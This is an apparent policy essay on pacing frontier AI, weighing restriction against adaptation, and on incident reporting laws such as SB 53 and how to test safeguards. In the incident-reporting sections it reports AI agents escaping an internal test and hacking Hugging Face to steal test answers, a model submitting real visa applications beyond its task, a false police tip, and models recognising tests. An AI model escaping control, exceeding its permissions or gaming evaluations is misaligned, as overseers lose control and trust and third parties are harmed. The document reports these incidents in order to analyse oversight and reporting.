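*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls for companies to improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for a US law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

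Anthropic has begun with a voluntary limit: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that this period could get longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

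The 14-day wait limits what Anthropic does with a new model in its own research, so it doesn't necessarily change when customers or criminals get that model's capabilities. Postponing the next model by six weeks gives everyone six more weeks to prepare for its capabilities, unless a competitor releases a model with similar capabilities first. That might be enough time to finish a software repair, but not to replace a hospital's equipment.

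Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait for each model generation wholly inadequate. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. If dangerously capable AI were six model generations away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days.

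Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The proposed law would partly address this objection, because its requirement to wait would also apply to Anthropic. But a company that helps write the rules could still shape them in its own favor.

### When adaptation would come too late

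The best argument for restricting a capability is that some threats spread faster than people can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an engineered virus copies itself while scientists are still working on a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder to get whatever AI can do. But that protection depends on governments acting, and most DNA screening is still voluntary. Until that changes, it seems reasonable to keep the weights of a model with a virologist's skills private.

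Irreversible steps also need more caution than reversible ones. Suppose a company isn't sure whether a new model is dangerous, and six months of testing would settle the question. The model would bring honest users $10 million of benefit a month, so waiting costs $60 million. If there is a 10% chance that publishing the weights would lead to $1 billion of damage, waiting prevents an average of $100 million of damage, so it is worthwhile.

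If the company instead offers the model only online and can withdraw it after the first $100 million of damage, waiting saves an average of just $10 million, so the company should offer the service now and keep the weights private until it has finished testing. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, waiting achieves less in both cases.

### How much surveillance restriction needs

As a capability gets cheaper to build, more people can build it, so a government trying to stop them all has to watch more people. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that this would lead governments from licensing AI models to controlling what researchers may publish and where they may work. They ask supporters of restriction to specify where they would stop.

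Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricting the weights of expert-level virology models, and their chip controls target advanced hardware, not home computers. But they don't explain what should happen once someone can train such a model on a few ordinary machines. Giving each restriction an expiry date would help. If a restriction lapses unless the government shows that it still prevents enough harm, officials can't keep expanding surveillance merely because the original rule has stopped working.

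Adaptation can require surveillance too. DNA suppliers keep customer records, and some proposals would make social media users prove who they are. Kapoor and Narayanan consider resilience far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, which is plausible, but they don't estimate the cost of either. Resilience also shifts much of the cost from AI companies to hospitals, banks and taxpayers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to put a dollar value on the lost freedom. A planner who agrees can rule out certain restrictions from the start instead of inventing a value.

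### When preparation becomes an excuse

A developer could cite society's preparations to justify releasing a dangerous model. Toner warns against taking comfort from the adaptation buffer, and says that each threat will need several large, urgent projects. A regulator can guard against this by counting only defences that already work. For example, hospital software that has been budgeted for shouldn't count until hospitals have installed it.

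Liability would also help. Hendrycks and colleagues propose presuming that developers are partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause significant harm. A developer that expected to pay for part of the damage would have a reason to check, before releasing a model, whether hospitals were ready.

Restricting access to a model can also give a government an excuse not to repair its water systems. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that restriction is tempting because a president can impose it on a few AI companies by order, while resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) favours a broad set of defences and calls resilience the most neglected of them.

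### A sequence for deciding

A planner could work through the choice in this order:

1. Pick one capability and one threat model. "Hacking" is too broad, because the answer for browsers may differ from the answer for water pumps.
2. List the defences that will be working when the capability spreads, and estimate the harm they will leave.
3. If people can tolerate that harm, adapt and leave the capability alone.
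4. If they can't, find out whether anyone can still restrict the capability, and for how long. If the weights are already public, look for something else that offenders need, such as DNA or bank accounts.
5. Calculate the Misuse-Use Tradeoff using the harm from step 2, and subtract the cost of running the restriction. If the harm is too uncertain, work out how likely it would have to be.
6. Choose the mildest restriction that does enough. Keeping records is milder than checking identities, which is milder than withholding the model from everyone.
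7. Decide who will use the time gained, what they must finish, and when the restriction will end.
8. If the remaining harm is still catastrophic, consider whether anyone should build the capability at all.

Here are some rough answers for late 2026:

| Capability | Can people adapt in time? | Can anyone restrict it? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a voice | Mostly, with better payment checks | No, it is already widespread | Adapt |
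| Undressing people in photos | Poorly, because victims can't get the images back | Partly, by removing apps | Ban the apps, and help victims |
| Finding software flaws, at the frontier | Yes for browsers, no for much old equipment | For some months | Give defenders access first, and isolate old equipment |
| Helping novices make dangerous viruses | Not yet | For a time, if developers keep the weights private | Restrict, and extend DNA screening |

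The last row could change as DNA screening improves. If every supplier reliably checked its orders, a novice with an AI-written recipe would find it much harder to get the DNA, and the case for withholding the model would weaken. Developers would still have to consider offenders who have their own synthesis machines, so the planner should repeat the second step before lifting the restriction.

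## Putting measures in place and checking that they work

An organisation can adopt a sensible measure without ever finding out whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people assess the risks, compare possible responses, then put the chosen ones in place and measure their effect. The results feed into the next assessment.

Suppose a company learns that fraudsters can imitate its director's voice. It compares training staff with requiring a second approval for large payments, and chooses the second approval. Six months later it finds that fraudsters have been breaking into the second approver's email account and approving their own requests. The company then has a new risk to assess, and might decide to accept approvals only from a separate device.

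The cycle has to keep up with the attackers. Abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview took less than five months to reach an open-weight model, so if a bank reviews its fraud checks once a year, this could happen twice between reviews.

### Who knows what, and when

Information about a risk can come at four points in a model's life. The last column shows what SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to disclose at each point.

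| Point | What people could learn | Who holds the information | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | How much computing power and what data a company plans to use | The developer and its suppliers | A published framework for managing risks, but no plans for particular models |
| Before release | What the model can do in tests for dangerous capabilities | The developer and any outside testers it admits | Published risk assessments, and regular summaries to the state of risks from the developer's own use |
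| In use | Who uses the model, and for what | The developer, unless people run their own copies | No figures on customers' use |
| After an incident | What went wrong and whom it hurt | Victims, banks, hospitals and police, as well as the developer | A report of each "critical safety incident" |

Earlier information leaves more time to prepare but is less certain. Bengio and colleagues note that tests before release have also become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested.

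Estimating a risk takes both developers' and governments' knowledge. Some information about use is visible only to the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). A health ministry could not have discovered this activity itself. But Gandhi and colleagues point out that governments are better placed to know how well prepared a region or an industry is.

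The summaries of internal use could give California an early warning, since companies may use a model themselves before they release it. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, says developers must send the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But a three-month delay would use up more than half of a five-month buffer.

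### What developers have to report

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks what they say. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy as much as to control risks now.

| Rules | In force | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
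| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Full enforcement from mid-2026 | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The EU timetable is the most detailed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must also look for incidents in news coverage and research.

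California's SB 53 did not cover the first big case after it took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers a short list of events outside evaluations, such as injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

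Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that such rules miss so much because most triggers, in SB 53's case, require confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know about the theft at once but never learn what the thieves did with the weights. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case.

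SB 53 also sets a high bar for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Twenty attacks that exploited the same fault and did $60 million of damage each would total $1.2 billion, but none would reach the bar alone. EU rules, by contrast, require financial companies to add up computer incidents that share a root cause.

Other harms have no clear beginning, so no single event would trigger a report. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest establishing the usual rate of such harms and raising the alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. They chose ten cases to test their own criteria, so they identify weaknesses in the rules but can't estimate the share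 of incidents the rules miss.

The US still has no general federal law requiring AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*.

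In October, after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems, the White House said developers must disclose incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance. In one of the incidents, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice visa form. When the form failed to load, the model found the State Department's real website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete applications.

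Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit this description. The guidance also covers near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

### What the reports have shown so far

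The public has learned almost nothing from mandatory reports. Californians can't obtain them through records requests, and the state may redact even the versions that legislators see (CalMatters, 2025). The first official summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). In August 2026 the chair of the responsible legislative committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

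Voluntary disclosures have been more informative. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. SB 53's 15-day reporting limit starts when a company discovers an incident, so a similar rule would not have shortened the time Anthropic took to notice, which was most of the delay. To shorten that time, a regulator would need to ask how quickly companies detect incidents as well as how quickly they report them.

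### How to test a measure

Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, for example, while software that detects AI-made content is not. This may be partly because a bank that runs a careful trial pays for all of it, while its competitors can use the results for free.

A test should start with a written prediction of which figure the measure will change: the number of attempts, the share that succeed or the loss from each success. A company might predict that requiring a second approval will cut the share of fraudulent requests it pays from 2% to below 1% within six months. Without a prediction, it can cite whichever figure happens to improve as evidence that the measure worked. If it tracks ten unrelated figures and each has a 5% chance of improving noticeably by luck, there is about a 40% chance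 that at least one will.

The company also needs a baseline, so it has to measure the same figure before it changes anything. Gandhi and colleagues lacked a baseline when they tested their assessment of national preparedness on Australia. Many of their sources ranked countries against each other, which showed how Australia compared with others but not whether it was ready.

Randomised trials, like the one that tested phishing training at a US hospital system, give the clearest evidence of whether a measure works. If everyone must eventually get the measure, an organisation can introduce it in stages, in random order, and compare those who have it with those still waiting. Britain's scam refund rule took effect for everyone at once, so there was no waiting group to use for comparison.

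Attackers can make such comparisons misleading by moving to targets that lack the new measure. Suppose a bank has two groups of branches, each group loses $100,000 a month to fraud, and the bank introduces a new check in one of them. Losses fall to $60,000 in that group but rise to $140,000 in the other. Comparing the groups suggests that the check cut fraud by 57%, although the bank is still losing $200,000 a month in total. The bank should therefore track total losses too.

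Trials work poorly for rare events. If each of 100 hospitals has a 2% chance of a serious attack in a year, they should expect two attacks in total. A measure that halved the risk would reduce that to one, but there would be one attack or none in about 40% of years even without the measure.

For rare events, an exercise is more useful. The hospitals could hire a team to attack their systems before and after the change, and record how often the team gets in and how long staff take to notice. An exercise can help estimate the attackers' success rate and the recovery time, but not how many real attackers will try. It's also easy to make the exercise too gentle, for instance by warning staff in advance.

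A policy sometimes creates a comparison by accident. The new US rules on DNA orders will divide suppliers into certified and uncertified, and researchers could send test orders to both. Careful suppliers will probably seek certification first, so the researchers should also test each supplier before it is certified.

### When a measure works and losses still grow

In the earlier voice fraud example, each successful fraud costs the victim $5,000. Banks might introduce a new check in the same year that cheap voice imitation increases the number of calls tenfold.

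| | Before | After, with the check | After, if the check did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Successful frauds | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total loss | $1 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |

If the success rate would otherwise have stayed at 2%, the check saved $7.5 million, even though losses have risen by 150%. Abandoning it would be a mistake, but the banks clearly also need to reduce the number of calls.

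The last column is based on the assumption that the 90,000 extra calls were as convincing as the original ones, but they could have been cruder. If only 0.6% of them would have succeeded without the check, there would have been 740 frauds in total, and the check prevented 240 of them, saving $1.2 million. Only a comparison with customers who don't yet have the check can show which estimate is closer.

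### Why fewer reports can be bad news

The number of reports depends on more than the number of incidents:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in a year. People notice 40% of them and report half of those, which makes 200 reports. The next year there are 1,500 incidents, but imitations have improved, so people notice only 25% and report 40% of those. Reports fall to 150 even though incidents have risen by half.

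The number of reports can also fall because companies are afraid to make them. A candid report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer notes that this could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation deals with this by investigating near misses without assigning blame. AI regulators could do the same for near misses while still penalising companies that conceal actual harm.

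An organisation can stage harmless incidents to check how many get reported. If it stages 50 and five reach its log, it can estimate that 150 real reports represent about 1,500 real incidents, provided the staged ones are about as easy to spot as real ones. A government can compare reports with victim surveys, hospital records and news coverage. If reports rise just after a new law takes effect, reporting has probably improved, so the first year's figure is a poor baseline.

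### What gets in the way

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why people may not act even when experts know what to do. One is that the knowledge doesn't reach everyone who needs it. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood. An AI company may know that its model can turn a software patch into an attack, but a small clinic won't start installing patches on the day they're released until it knows this too.

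Weak institutions are another obstacle. The benefits of preparing are spread widely, so each organisation has a reason to leave the spending to others. Organisations also depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports were ready to operate fairly soon, but flights remained delayed because damage to roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that tests only its own backup systems could be disrupted by a failure at its water supplier.

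Delay can also make a problem harder to fix. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of sudden job losses, which could cause instability that makes it harder for a government to respond than if it had acted when automation began.

The remaining obstacle is poor coordination between countries. In 2024, one reported reason companies had not given Britain's safety institute access to new models before release was the difficulty of dealing with institutes in several countries. Incident reporting now has a similar problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident, so nobody can simply add California's count of incidents to Europe's.

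The rules could soon change within the United States too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, says the bill would override California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It warns that if a court then struck down the federal duties, the states might still be unable to enforce their own. A single national rule would make the figures easier to compare, provided the courts didn't strike it down.

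### The nine recommendations at the end of 2026

Bernardi and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with nine recommendations. Several are hard to classify as met or unmet because a law or programme exists but leaves out much of what the paper recommended.

Outside scrutiny is one way to check that measures work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research organisations investigate, but only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). California doesn't require them.

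Whistleblower protection is also patchy. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. The publication of risk assessments also depends on companies keeping their promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released models without publishing assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

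The funding recommendation was to provide enough money to adapt in time. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in British government grants. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, one of which is AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

| Recommendation | Score | Evidence |
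|---|---|---|
| Measure and predict AI risks | Partly done | Government institutes test frontier models, but models increasingly recognise tests |
| Build outside scrutiny | Partly done | Outsiders investigate, mostly on terms the companies set |
| Set up incident reporting | Partly done | Laws exist, but California's missed the Hugging Face attack |
| Release models in stages | Partly done | Anthropic and Z.ai delayed wider access to models with strong hacking skills, but by choice |
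| Improve AI literacy | Partly done | Companies fund programmes, with little evidence that they work |
| Sanction known harmful uses | Done for sexual deepfakes | The US and the UK have made them a crime |
| Use AI for defence | Partly done | AI finds flaws quickly, but maintainers had patched only 12% of those reported by November |
| Secure international cooperation | Partly done | British and American institutes test models together, but DNA screening rules differ widely |
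| Invest in adaptation | Not done | Known funding is small, and nobody has shown that it is sufficient |

These scores only record whether people acted, so they don't show whether harm decreased. Even for the laws against sexual deepfakes, the effect on harm is unknown. Better incident reporting should probably come first, because without it governments will struggle to tell which of the other eight measures are working.
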